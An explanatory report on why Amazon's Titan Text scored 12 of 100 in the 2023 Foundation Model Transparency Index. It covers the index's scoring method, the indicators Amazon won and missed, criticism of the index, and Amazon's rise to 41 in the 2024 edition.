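# Amazon Titan Text's Lowest Score in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index

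## How the index scored companies, and what Titan Text was in 2023

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford University, MIT and Princeton scored ten AI companies on how much they told the public about their main AI model, and Amazon came last. Its model, Titan Text, scored 12 out of 100. The average was 37, and the highest score was 54, for Meta's Llama 2.

The researchers called their scorecard the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the index). A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best known in 2023, and also the team's favorite example of the problem. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 openly declined to describe the model's size, its training data or the hardware behind it. They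 saw a pattern they knew from social media, where companies had kept quiet about how they moderated content and shared user data, and the public learned of the harm afterwards. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the project's website, carried the same warning. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which runs the index.)

The team also wanted the scores to help governments. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch article from CRFM's parent institute, Rishi Bommasani said that without disclosure regulators cannot ask the right questions about copyright, labor practices or energy use. Amazon had some reason to care about this, because in July 2023 it made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to report publicly on its AI systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses.

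The index scored companies on what they disclosed, not on how they behaved. Stanford HAI explained that a company that admits to paying its data workers less than a living wage still earns the point for admitting it. Amazon's score of 12 means that for 88 of the 100 questions, the researchers did not find a public answer that met their standard. The score does not measure whether Titan Text was a bad or unsafe model.

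### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The researchers call the 100 questions indicators, and each is worth one point. They drew the questions from earlier research on AI and from social media, where consumer protection practices are more mature, and consulted outside researchers before settling the final list. The questions fall into three domains, each divided into subdomains: upstream (what went into building the model), model (the model itself) and downstream (how the company distributes the model and how people use it).

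| Domain | Points | Subdomains, with the number of questions in each | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Data 10, data labor 7, compute 7, methods 4, data access 2, data mitigations 2 | "Is the compute required for building the model disclosed?" |
| Model | 33 | Risks 7, model basics 6, capabilities 5, model mitigations 5, model access 3, limitations 3, trustworthiness 2, inference 2 | "For all components of the model, is the associated model size disclosed?" |
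| Downstream | 35 | Distribution 7, impact 7, usage policy 5, model behavior policy 3, user data protection 3, model updates 3, feedback 3, user interface 2, downstream documentation 2 | "Is a feedback mechanism disclosed?" |

"Compute" here means computing power, "mitigations" are safeguards, and "inference" is the running of a finished model.

Every question counts the same, so subjects with more questions carry more weight. Data counts five times as much as trustworthiness. A company earns as much for stating that its model takes text as input, which all ten did, as for reporting how much computing power it used in training, which none did precisely enough. Bommasani and colleagues describe the question about input as "very generous". A score of 12 could in principle come from twelve hard disclosures or twelve easy ones.

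To earn a point, a company had to state the information explicitly in its documentation or link to it. Vague statements earned nothing, but a plain statement that the company did not do something generally earned the point. For example, a company that reported having no means of redress for users who suffer harm would have satisfied the question about redress. Companies therefore missed points mostly by saying nothing, and a reader can't tell from a zero whether a company was keeping the information secret, had not yet written it down, or had nothing to describe.

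### From search to score

The team chose established companies that it could score again in later years, selecting them for influence and variety. It scored each company on a single flagship model. The researchers used their judgment to pick the model that seemed most prominent or most capable, guided by the company's own public description. For Amazon, they picked Titan Text.

Many downstream questions concern the service through which customers reach a model, so the researchers also scored each company on a distribution channel. Amazon's was Amazon Bedrock, a platform that sells access to several companies' models. Three others of the ten companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Stability AI, also offered models on Bedrock, but the researchers scored them on their own services. Anthropic's disclosures about its Claude models did not count toward Amazon's score.

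The researchers accepted only information that the company had made public by September 15, 2023. They first assembled a short list of central documents for each company, then worked through the questions with Google searches restricted to the company's site, each combining the model's name with a keyword. To find out about GPT-4's energy use, for instance, they searched OpenAI's site for "energy" and for the stem "efficien", and read the first ten results. They used private browser windows so that their search histories would not affect the results, and saved archived copies of the pages they relied on. They stopped looking once a single piece of evidence settled a question. If the searches turned up nothing about a distribution channel, they tried the channel itself where they could.

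The list of central documents for Titan Text had three entries: the product page, the reference manual for programmers using Bedrock, and the acceptable use policy for all of Amazon's cloud services. Meta's list also had three entries, but they were a research paper on Llama 2, a model card (a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs) and a guide to responsible use. Amazon's list had no document of that kind.

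For the other nine companies, the researchers searched a whole website or a whole branch of one, but for Amazon the protocol names only the Titan section of the Bedrock pages. They could have missed relevant information elsewhere on Amazon's large cloud site, unless it was in one of the three listed documents or Amazon pointed it out later. Kevin Klyman, one of the two lead authors, defended the general approach to Stanford HAI, arguing that if so thorough a search did not find the information, the company had not been transparent about it. That is a reasonable standard for information the public is supposed to be able to use, but it makes the score depend partly on where the researchers looked. For the 2024 edition, they asked companies to submit reports instead (Stanford CRFM, 2024).

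The index used only public documents as evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that governments or a developer's clients may know more than the public does. The difference may be large for a product that only selected customers can use.

Two researchers scored each company on each question without consulting one another, and for every answer they recorded the score, the source and a written justification. Ten companies and 100 questions make 1,000 pairs. The scorers agreed on 85.2% of them, which leaves 148 on which they differed. Some of the agreement would have come about by luck, because two people who guess at yes-or-no questions will often guess alike. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

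kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The index's scorers reached 0.67, which by a common convention counts as "substantial" agreement. Together with the raw agreement rate, this implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 55% of the pairs. When scorers differed, usually one had missed a piece of information or they had read the question differently, and they discussed each case until they agreed on an answer. The agreement rate covers all ten companies together, so it doesn't show how clear-cut Amazon's answers were.

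The researchers then sent leaders at each company the full set of questions and the company's 100 scores, with sources and justifications, and gave them two business weeks to reply. They promised to keep the correspondence private. All ten companies replied, and eight disputed particular scores: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. On average, these eight contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points, for a total of about 70 challenges and a net gain of 10 points.

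Bommasani and colleagues do not say how many scores Amazon contested or how many points it won. Amazon's score of 12 is the figure after this round, and it was still 12 when *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a reviewed journal. A few more successful challenges would not have changed Amazon's rank, since Inflection, the next company up, had 21 points. Amazon could not improve its score by publishing something new during those two weeks, because a challenge had to rest on information that was already public on September 15.

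### Titan Text and Amazon Bedrock

Amazon announced Titan and Bedrock together on April 13, 2023, in *AWS Announces New Tools for Building with Generative AI* (Sivasubramanian, 2023). Sivasubramanian was vice president for data and machine learning at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm. Bedrock lets a customer's software send requests to a foundation model and get the output back while AWS runs the machines. Customers can also adapt a model with their own data, and AWS said that as few as 20 examples would be enough. The first models came from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon.

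Titan was Amazon's own contribution, and at first it consisted of two models. One generated text and could summarize documents, draft blog posts, sort texts into categories, answer questions and pull facts out of a passage. The index later scored this model as Titan Text. The other, Titan Embeddings, turned text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, for use in search and personalized recommendations. Amazon did not release the text model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so outsiders could not download it and examine it independently.

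Almost nobody could use Titan Text in April 2023. Bedrock was in "limited preview", and AWS said it had been "previewing Amazon's new Titan FMs [foundation models] with a few customers" and would make them more widely available in the coming months. The private preview had therefore begun before the April 13 announcement, though Amazon gave no start date.

Bedrock reached general availability, meaning that any customer could sign up, on September 28, 2023 (Crouse, 2023). Amazon's announcement named Titan Embeddings as the first Titan model to become generally available, although the headline of Crouse's article, *Amazon's Bedrock and Titan Generative AI Services Enter General Availability*, suggests that all of Titan came out that day. Durner, a software developer, checked what an ordinary account could request and found Titan Text still in private preview (*Amazon Bedrock is GA*). Fortune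 (2023) described it the same way on October 24, after the index's scores had come out.

AWS made two versions of Titan Text generally available in five cloud regions on November 29, 2023 (AWS, 2023). Titan Text Express, the larger version, could handle up to 8,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Titan Text Lite could handle 4,000 and was faster, and AWS recommended it to customers who wanted a cheaper model they could customize. Durner quotes a notice from Amazon that Titan Text Large would be called Titan Text G1 - Express from September 18. The index had scored the model simply as "Titan Text", and AWS did not say in November how much the released versions differed from the preview version.

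The cut-off date of September 15 fell five months after Amazon announced Titan Text, 13 days before Bedrock opened to everyone and 75 days before Titan Text did. The scores came out on October 18, still six weeks before the model's general release. Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless classed Titan Text with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as a model available through a programming interface, although their scheme also had a category for staged releases to initial testers.

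The index used the same hundred questions whatever a model's stage of release, and Amazon later complained about the timing. Some questions cover things a company would normally publish only when a product goes on sale, such as a change log or usage figures by country. Amazon could have answered others, including those on training data and computing power, before the first customer tried the model.

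## Where the 12 points came from

Amazon's 12 points came from two of the index's three domains: six from questions about the model itself and six from questions about its distribution and use. Bommasani and colleagues reported that Amazon scored 0 of 32 upstream and that all ten companies scored at least 6 in each of the other two domains. Two numbers that are both at least 6 and add up to 12 must both be 6:

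0 (upstream) + 6 (model) + 6 (downstream) = 12

The later journal version by Bommasani and colleagues prints each company's domain scores in whole points, and they confirm the split.

| Company and flagship model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
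| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere, Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Amazon, Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37 |

Amazon scored 25 points below the average and nine below Inflection. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average, was 14.2 points, so Amazon was about 1.8 standard deviations below the average.

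Amazon's score of 0 in the upstream domain does little to explain why it came last. AI21 Labs and Inflection also scored 0 there, and the seven companies that did not release their models' weights averaged 3 points out of 32. Amazon fell behind these companies in the other two domains, mostly in the downstream one, where the other nine companies all scored between 14 and 21. It trailed Inflection by one point in the model domain and eight in the downstream domain, and AI21 Labs by five and eight.

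### Nine points in the chart and three outside it

Bommasani and colleagues also published a chart showing the percentage of available points that each company earned in 13 larger subdomains. Multiplying a percentage by the number of questions in the subdomain gives the number of points. For example, Amazon's 43% in distribution is 3 of 7 points.

| Subdomain | Amazon, as published | Amazon, in points | Average of the ten companies |
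|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0% | 0 of 10 | 20% |
| Data labor | 0% | 0 of 7 | 17% |
| Compute | 0% | 0 of 7 | 17% |
| Methods | 0% | 0 of 4 | 48% |
| Model basics | 33% | 2 of 6 | 63% |
| Model access | 33% | 1 of 3 | 57% |
| Capabilities | 20% | 1 of 5 | 62% |
| Risks | 0% | 0 of 7 | 24% |
| Model mitigations | 20% | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Distribution | 43% | 3 of 7 | 59% |
| Usage policy | 20% | 1 of 5 | 44% |
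| Feedback | 0% | 0 of 3 | 30% |
| Impact | 0% | 0 of 7 | 11% |
| All 13 | | 9 of 76 | |

These add up to 9 points. The other 3 came from the ten smaller subdomains that the chart leaves out, which contain the remaining 24 questions. According to the scores for individual indicators, Amazon got one point under limitations, two under user data protection, and none in the other eight.

### The twelve indicators Amazon won

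| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that got it |
|---|---|---|
| Input modality | Saying what kinds of input the model takes | 10 |
| Output modality | Saying what kinds of output it produces | 10 |
| Black box external model access | Letting outsiders send the model inputs and receive its outputs | 9 |
| Capabilities description | Describing several things the model can do | 9 |
| Third party evaluation of limitations | Making it possible for independent parties to test the model's limits | 9 |
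| Mitigations description | Describing several safeguards against the model's risks | 7 |
| Release process | Explaining how the company released the model, such as who got access when | 8 |
| Distribution channels | Naming all the channels the company knows of | 10 |
| Terms of service | Publishing terms that cover most of those channels | 10 |
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | Disclosing at least two of the three | 10 |
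| User data protection policy | Explaining how the company stores, accesses and shares user data | 10 |
| Permitted and prohibited use of user data | Stating what the company may and may not do with that data | 10 |

The first six points belong to the model domain and the last six to the downstream domain. All ten companies earned seven of these points, the only seven of the index's 100 that every company earned. At least seven companies earned each of the other five, so Amazon disclosed nothing that was rare among the ten.

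Four of the downstream points concern terms of service, acceptable uses and the handling of user data. Large cloud companies normally publish such terms for all their services, so Amazon may have earned these points without writing much specifically about Titan Text. For instance, the acceptable use policy on the researchers' list of central documents covered all of AWS.

Two of the model points depended on access. The index gives the point for black box access even if a company restricts who may use the model, as long as it discloses the restrictions. It gives the point for third party evaluation of limitations if such tests are possible, even if nobody has run one. Amazon earned both points while Titan Text was in private preview. Inflection, whose model the researchers classed as closed to outsiders, earned neither. Classing Titan Text as available through a programming interface therefore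 probably helped Amazon.

Amazon earned a few points that much higher-ranked companies missed. Meta, which ranked first, missed the point for describing its model's capabilities. Hugging Face and Stability AI, which ranked second and fourth, missed the point for describing safeguards. But Amazon earned no other points in either subdomain.

### The points it missed

Amazon scored zero on 88 of the 100 questions. No company won a point on 18 of those, including the ones on the copyright status of training data and the number of people a model affects. At least one competitor had disclosed the required information for each of the other 70.

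Nine of those 70 were points that at least seven of the other nine companies had won:

- disclaimers for users, and a way to report feedback (all nine others)
- a model card or similar central document, a demonstration of capabilities, a description of limitations, a notice to users that they are dealing with an AI system, and central documentation for people building on the model (eight others)
- a versioning protocol and a change log (seven others)

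With all nine, Amazon would have had 21 points and tied with Inflection.

The disclaimers and the notice to users make up the user interface subdomain. To score it, the researchers generally had to open a company's service and look at what a user sees. Amazon had no publicly available interface before September 15, so it could not receive either point, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Anthropic had an interface but still missed the point for the notice, because the only hint that users were talking to an AI system was the phrase "Message Claude."

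To earn the feedback point, a company needed a working channel for outsiders to report problems with the model. Amazon was the only company without a public channel. The other two feedback points required summaries of the feedback received and of government inquiries, and no company provided either.

Amazon also lost all three points for model updates. The points were for version numbers that tell users exactly which model they are getting, a log of what changed between versions, and a policy on what happens when the company retires a model. These matter to customers who have built software on a model, because an unannounced change can alter how that software behaves. Inflection also scored 0. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that this may be partly because both companies' models were at an earlier stage of release.

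The private preview could plausibly explain these six zeros: two for the interface, one for feedback and three for updates. Even with those six points, Amazon would have scored 18 and still come last.

Amazon's zeros on risks and testing are harder to blame on the preview. Six companies won the point for describing risks, which required covering both harm from ordinary use, such as bias or made-up answers, and malicious use, such as fraud. Amazon, like Inflection and Google, won the point for describing safeguards but not the one for describing the risks those safeguards were meant to reduce. Bommasani and colleagues complained that the link between stated risks and stated safeguards was often vague or missing across the industry.

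Amazon did no better on test results. The index gave points for publishing measurements of a model's capabilities, of unintentional harms such as bias, and of intentional harms such as fraud by the model's first release, and Amazon won none of them. Six companies had published qualifying measurements of capabilities, but only Meta and Google had for unintentional harms, and none had for intentional harms.

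Amazon could have won some of the missing upstream points with very short answers. One point was for disclosing who owned the main hardware used to build the model. Five companies won it but Amazon did not, even though the index's definition lists Amazon Web Services as an example of an owner. Another was for disclosing which third parties had helped to develop the model, and a company could win it by stating that it had worked alone. Other answers would have taken more work or revealed more, such as those on the sources of the training data and the wages of the people who labeled it. Hugging Face won 21 of the 32 upstream points, but its model, BLOOMZ, came out of an open research collaboration that published its data. Meta is a closer comparison because it is also a large company, and it won 14.

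### The easy improvements

Bommasani and colleagues thought the lowest scorers could gain from "straightforward changes related to some of the least challenging indicators." Their first group of examples was better documentation, including change logs, versioning protocols, model cards and central documentation for people building on the model. The second was clearer policies on how people may use the model, how it should behave and how the company retires old versions. The third was information they considered unlikely to hurt a company's competitive position or compromise safety, such as basic details about methods, dependencies and feedback.

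The documentation would have earned Amazon 4 more points, the policies up to 8, and the third group up to 7 if Amazon had answered every question on methods and feedback. Those 19 points would have raised its total to 31, above AI21 Labs but still below the average. This count is generous because it includes the two feedback questions that no company answered. However, it leaves out the points for describing limitations and reporting test results, which a good model card would normally do.

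To reach the average of 37, Amazon would have had to make at least some of the harder disclosures, such as those about training data, computing power or tests for harm.

### Why some sources give 11 or 13

A Reuters story from the day of the index's release, *Stanford researchers issue AI transparency report, urge tech companies to reveal more* (Tong, 2023), gave Amazon 11 points instead of 12. It also gave Meta 53 and OpenAI 47, each one point below the published score. Since all three scores are one point low, Tong may have been working from an earlier set, but the story doesn't explain the difference.

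The figure of 13% comes from the chart of 13 subdomains, whose bottom row gives each company's average. For Amazon the calculation is:

(33.3 + 33.3 + 20 + 20 + 42.9 + 20 + seven zeros) / 13 = 13.0

This average gives every subdomain the same weight, however many questions it contains. Amazon's 1 point of 3 for model access therefore counts as much as its 0 of 10 for data, which pushes the average up. Pooling the questions instead gives 9 of 76, or 11.8%. The average also excludes the ten subdomains missing from the chart. The effect is larger for AI21 Labs, which has 25 points in the index but only 20% in the chart, where it appears level with Inflection.

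## Objections to the score, and the replies

The press mostly reported the index as a failure of the whole industry, with Amazon as the worst example. Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* opened with "A damning assessment" and mentioned Amazon's rank only near the end, next to the company's defense. Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs*, called Amazon's score of 12 "strikingly low" but noted that Titan Text was still in private preview. Silicon Republic's *Leading AI models are lacking in transparency, report claims* also gave the score as 12, while Reuters and the Indian news site ThePrint gave 11.

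Bommasani and colleagues said little about Amazon in particular. They called its score "especially low" and noted that, even without Amazon, about 30 points separated Meta at the top from Inflection at the bottom. Klyman's comments to Axios were about all ten companies, none of which had released information about the real-world impact of their models. Bommasani would not tell Lazzaro how Amazon had responded to its score, because the team had promised to keep the correspondence private.

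### The private preview

Amazon spokesperson Nathan Strauss told Axios that Titan Text was still in private preview and that "it would be premature to gauge the transparency of a foundation model" before general availability. In that statement, he did not dispute any particular score, although Amazon had contested some in private.

Strauss was right about the stage of release, but Amazon had announced the model in April and let selected customers use it, and the researchers classed it as available through a programming interface. Amazon also promoted the model, which makes it harder to argue that questions about it were premature. In *AI Safety Summit*, its statement for the British government's November 2023 meeting, the company described the Titan models, including Titan Text, as models "that customers can use to power their generative AI applications."

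Titan Text being in preview is a better excuse for some of Amazon's 88 zeros than for others. The table sorts the zeros roughly into three groups. The last column counts those on questions where at least one other company scored the point.

| Could the preview explain the zero? | Questions | Amazon's zeros | Won by another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, plausibly | User interface, model updates, feedback, impact (including usage statistics) | 15 | 8 |
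| Perhaps | Outside evaluations of capabilities, risks and safeguards; rules for outside access to the model and to usage data; enforcement of the usage policy, with reasons and appeals; products that use the model; documentation for people building on it | 11 | 9 |
| No | Everything upstream; model size and design; the company's own tests; descriptions of limitations and risks; model behavior policy; license and others | 62 | 53 |

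If Amazon had won all eight available points in the first group, it would have had 20, one fewer than Inflection. With the nine in the second group as well, it would have had 29, passing both Inflection and AI21 Labs but still eight points below the average. The preview could therefore explain Amazon's last place, but only on a very generous reading, since no company won all 17 of those points and OpenAI came closest with 15.

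Most of the zeros are in the third group. Amazon could have described its training data, computing power and model size during a preview, perhaps with a note that the figures might change before launch. Other companies also withheld some of this information. Eight of the ten companies did not disclose their model's size.

Amazon's actions after the launch are better evidence than its reasons at the time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored Titan Text Express when any customer could use it, and Amazon still received no points for data or compute. For the December 2025 edition, Amazon submitted a report on a newer model, Nova Premier. When asked which of its products supplied usage data for training, it answered, "Amazon does not disclose this information publicly" (Stanford CRFM, *Amazon Transparency Report*). Amazon's silence about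 how it trains its models therefore had little to do with the preview.

### Documentation or transparency

The most detailed criticism of the index came from researchers who work on open models, and it was not about Amazon. Lambert (2023) wrote *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, and published it on October 26, 2023. A revised version is on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. The four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ, Hugging Face's entry in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

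Critics argued that the index "really measures how well-documented a commercial product is" and confuses a model with a hosted service. Researchers make a model once, and can describe it in a paper and release it for download. A company maintains a hosted service as a product, with terms of service and sometimes several models behind it. Questions about appeals against enforcement, or about telling users that they are talking to an AI system, make sense for a service but not for a research project.

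The critics also objected to how the index distributes its points. By their count, it gives only 3 of 100 points for outside access to a model's weights and training data, which they considered the two most basic matters. GPT-4 got half the points for methods and model basics, although in their judgment OpenAI had published nothing substantial about how it made the model. They thought a transparency index built for researchers would give GPT-4 0 instead of 48.

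Their other main worry was that companies would game the index. They cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A rich company could hire staff to write a document for every question without revealing anything useful, which they said would make transparency a "mostly pay-to-win game."

The factual errors they alleged mostly concern BLOOMZ:

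- The index gave BLOOMZ no point for naming the owner of its computing hardware, but they said the BLOOMZ paper names the owner.
- It gave no credit for some details of the training data, although the model card links to them.
- It took away at least seven points for matters that they believed the model's license covers.
- More than ten questions, such as the number of people affected, could not sensibly apply to a model that anyone can download.

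The critics rescored BLOOMZ at 87, compared with 53 in the index, and later lowered their score to 85. The first version of their critique wrongly claimed that the index did not reward releasing weights. The index team replied that releasing weights helps a company on six questions. The critics acknowledged overlooking one of these, on full outside access to the model, but noted that GPT-4 had scored on the other five although OpenAI had not released its weights.

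Before the critique appeared, the index's authors had already conceded in AI Snake Oil's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023) that many of the questions were easier for closed models to satisfy, though they noted that open developers had scored higher anyway. According to Lambert, co-author Shayne Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something about transparency despite them. The authors did not adopt the new score for BLOOMZ, and the 2025 journal version by Bommasani and colleagues still ranks Meta first with 54.

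If the critics' central argument is correct, Amazon looks worse. They thought the index favored hosted commercial services, and Titan Text on Bedrock is one. Amazon won none of the 3 points for weights and training data. If GPT-4 deserves 0 from researchers, Titan Text surely does too, since Amazon won no points for methods. The complaint about pay-to-win scoring doesn't help Amazon either, because a company of its size could easily have paid for the documents. That complaint matters more for judging a later rise in a company's score.

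Two of the criticisms do apply to Titan Text. One is that keyword searches miss documents. EleutherAI gave no example of a missed Amazon document, but the researchers had searched only a narrow part of Amazon's site. The first reason they gave for switching to company reports in 2024 was that the earlier search might have missed information.

The other objection is that the index often has several questions about one thing. For example, one question is whether a company has tested its model for unintentional harm, and another is whether outsiders could reproduce the test. The index has five such pairs, covering capabilities, unintentional harm, intentional harm, safeguards and trustworthiness. Amazon scored 0 on all ten questions. Without the five follow-up questions, however, it would have scored 12 out of 95 and still come last.

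### One list for every company

Amazon offers Titan Text to businesses that build their own products on it, and some of the index's questions are a poor fit for such a company. Amazon may not know how many people use its customers' products or where those people live. The customer also usually designs the user interface. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in the 2024 edition that developers generally don't know how people use a model unless the company deploying it monitors this and tells them.

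This objection explains little of the gap between Amazon and its competitors. No company earned the points for affected individuals, market sectors or geography. AI21 Labs and Cohere also supplied models through programming interfaces for other companies to build on, and they scored 25 and 34. AI21 Labs' score then rose by 50 points in the 2024 edition, which used the same hundred questions, so a company that sells its model in a similar way can evidently score well.

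A harder problem is that developers may privately tell business customers more than they publish. Some companies told the researchers in 2024 that they were much more open with customers than they could be in public. The index gives no credit for this, which its authors list as a limitation. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues had presumed that developers tell the companies deploying their models more than they publish, but warned that those companies might still not get the relevant information. They advised the companies to negotiate for public disclosure in their contracts. Amazon's preview customers may also have been better informed, but the index was meant to measure what the public could find out.

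In the journal version, Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledged a limitation missing from the 2023 paper: companies with larger legal teams, or more staff to write documentation, are likely to score higher. They urged caution about using the results against particular companies. This is a fair defense for a small startup but a weak one for a company as large as Amazon.

### Half-answers and generous scoring

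Bommasani and colleagues admit that a company that gave a partial answer could end up with the same zero as one that gave none. They tried to limit the problem by splitting complicated subjects into several questions, but the critics objected that this counts the same thing repeatedly. Asking seven questions about risk testing shows real differences between companies that a single question would hide, but it also gives the subject extra weight in the total.

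Some of Amazon's zeros may be for partial disclosures, but probably not many, because the researchers scored generously. They usually rounded up when an answer seemed worth half a point, and they gave companies the benefit of the doubt in gray areas. They acknowledge that some scores may be higher than the documentation deserves as a result, and Amazon's 12 could be one of them.

The scoring was not always equally generous to every developer. All three open developers got the point for disclosing how many applications depend on their model because Hugging Face lists some of those applications. "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" called that list a poor proxy. Amazon had no comparable public list.

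"The Foundation Model Transparency Index" says that companies received points for explicitly stating that they do not share a piece of information. The scoring can't have followed this rule consistently, because OpenAI had openly declined to disclose GPT-4's size and training compute and scored 0 on both. Amazon therefore could not have counted on earning points by saying what it would not disclose.

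Companies' written answers did not make it much easier to decide whether to award a point. When companies answered every question themselves in 2024, the two scorers initially disagreed on 206 of 1,400 scores, almost the same rate as in 2023. Scoring any single point clearly involves judgment, but scorers would have had to decide against Amazon nine times to account for the gap between its score and Inflection's.

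Amazon's rank also depends on which companies the researchers chose to score. They left out developers in East Asia that they considered important enough to evaluate, because these companies often published too little information for the researchers to attempt an evaluation. Amazon came last of the ten companies scored, but it might not have come last if more had been included.

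## How Amazon's score rose to 41 in 2024

The second edition of the index came out on May 21, 2024, and SiliconANGLE covered it the same day in *Stanford HAI says generative AI model transparency is improving* (2024). Amazon's score had risen from 12 to 41 in seven months. This 29-point gain was the third largest, after AI21 Labs' 50 points and Hugging Face's 32. The other five returning companies gained an average of about eight points.

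Despite its higher score, Amazon ranked second from last in 2024, as the average had also risen, from 37 to 58. Only Adept, a newcomer to the index, scored lower, with 33. Amazon was again last among the eight companies that appeared in both editions. A score of 41 would have placed it fifth in 2023, just ahead of Google.

The two averages cover different groups of companies. In 2023 the researchers chose which companies to score, but in 2024 they needed the companies to cooperate. They invited 19, and 14 agreed, according to Stanford CRFM. Companies that volunteer for a test of openness are probably more open than those that decline, so the 17-point gap between Amazon and the new average may exaggerate how far it trailed the industry.

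### Reports instead of searches

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024) kept the same 100 questions and the same standards for awarding points, but changed how the researchers got the answers. Each company now picked its own flagship model and submitted a transparency report with an answer to every question. The researchers scored the answers, discussed them with the company and published the finished report once the company had approved it.

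Amazon reported on Titan Text Express, the larger of the two versions it had released in November 2023. Amazon could cite any page on its enormous website, of which the researchers had searched only a small part in 2023. It could also, for the first time, earn points for information it had never published, because the report would make that information public.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much the old searches could miss. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) returned to searching by hand for six companies that had not submitted reports, and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 questions per company, mostly in the downstream domain, where information tends to be scattered over many pages. The agent also missed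 things the researchers had found on eight questions per company.

Some of Amazon's 29 new points could be for information it had already published in 2023. Its documentation is scattered, and the 2023 search covered little of it. However, overlooked information doesn't always add a point, since it may be too vague or repeat something the researchers already had.

### Where the 41 points came from

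Amazon's 2024 transparency report prints a score beside each answer. Adding them up gives:

| Domain | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (of 32) | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Model (of 33) | 6 | 19 | +13 |
| Downstream (of 35) | 6 | 19 | +13 |
| Total | 12 | 41 | +29 |

Amazon now had more than half the available points in the model and downstream domains. Its 19 points in each would have placed it third in the model domain in 2023 and tied it with Google for second in the downstream domain. Its upstream score would only have matched Cohere's.

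The largest gains were in capabilities, usage policy, model basics and risks. At least 12 of the 29 points Amazon gained came from other parts of the index, because only 19 points were still available in these four subdomains after 2023, and Amazon missed at least two of them.

Amazon gained no points in data, compute, mitigations or impact, which together make up more than a quarter of the questions. Its three upstream points must have come from the smaller subdomains of data labor, methods, data access and data mitigations.

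The whole industry was weak in most of these areas. Stanford CRFM found no real progress in disclosing the copyright status of training data, whether safeguards work, or how many people use the models and where. However, at least four companies included previously unreleased information about computing power or energy use in their reports, and Amazon could have done the same.

### Launch documents and new disclosures

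The researchers marked an answer as a new disclosure if the information had not been public before the 2024 process began. The 14 companies made new disclosures on an average of 16.6 questions each. Only about five answers in Amazon's report are marked as new, and four of those earned points.

About 25 of Amazon's 29 additional points come from information that was already public when the researchers asked for reports. Most of the answers cite either the documentation for Amazon Bedrock or the AI Service Card for Titan Text, a public document on the model's intended uses, limits, tests and safeguards. Amazon published the card at the end of November 2023, when it released the model to all customers. That was too late for the first index, and the second did not count the card as new because it was already public.

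The card was still a gain in openness, because customers and researchers could now read things about Titan Text that Amazon had not disclosed in September. But Amazon would probably have published it even without the score of 12 on the index. It had been publishing such cards for its other AI services since 2022, and it had already promised the White House public reports of this kind.

The Bedrock documentation is harder to date because Amazon revises those pages in place. The researchers' list of central documents included the programmers' reference manual, so part of the documentation existed before the 2023 cut-off. Points based on these pages could come from text written for the launch, or from older text that the researchers had missed or that Amazon now explained better.

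The timing partly supports what Amazon had told Axios, that it was premature to judge Titan Text during a private preview. Most of the missing documentation arrived with the launch, but Amazon could have published some of it earlier. Even on a generous count, the preview could explain only 26 of Amazon's zeros in 2023. Seven of those were on questions about impact, where Amazon gained nothing in 2024, so the launch could account for at most 19 of the 29 points Amazon gained. At least ten points must therefore be for questions that Amazon could have answered during the preview, such as those on the model's basic design, risks and limitations.

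### The comparison with AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs submitted the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years, so its rise from 25 to 75 did not come from a product launch. Wan and colleagues report that new information accounted for roughly half of its 2024 points, or about 37. That equals about three quarters of its 50-point gain. For Amazon, the four new disclosures that earned points make up about a seventh of the gain.

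AI21 Labs was also more willing than Amazon to disclose the resources used in training. It reported 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It put carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tons, a range too wide to be of much use, but scores on the index depend more on disclosure than on precision. Amazon gave no such figures for Titan Text, though it was surely in a better position than AI21 Labs to measure the energy its machines used, since it runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses.

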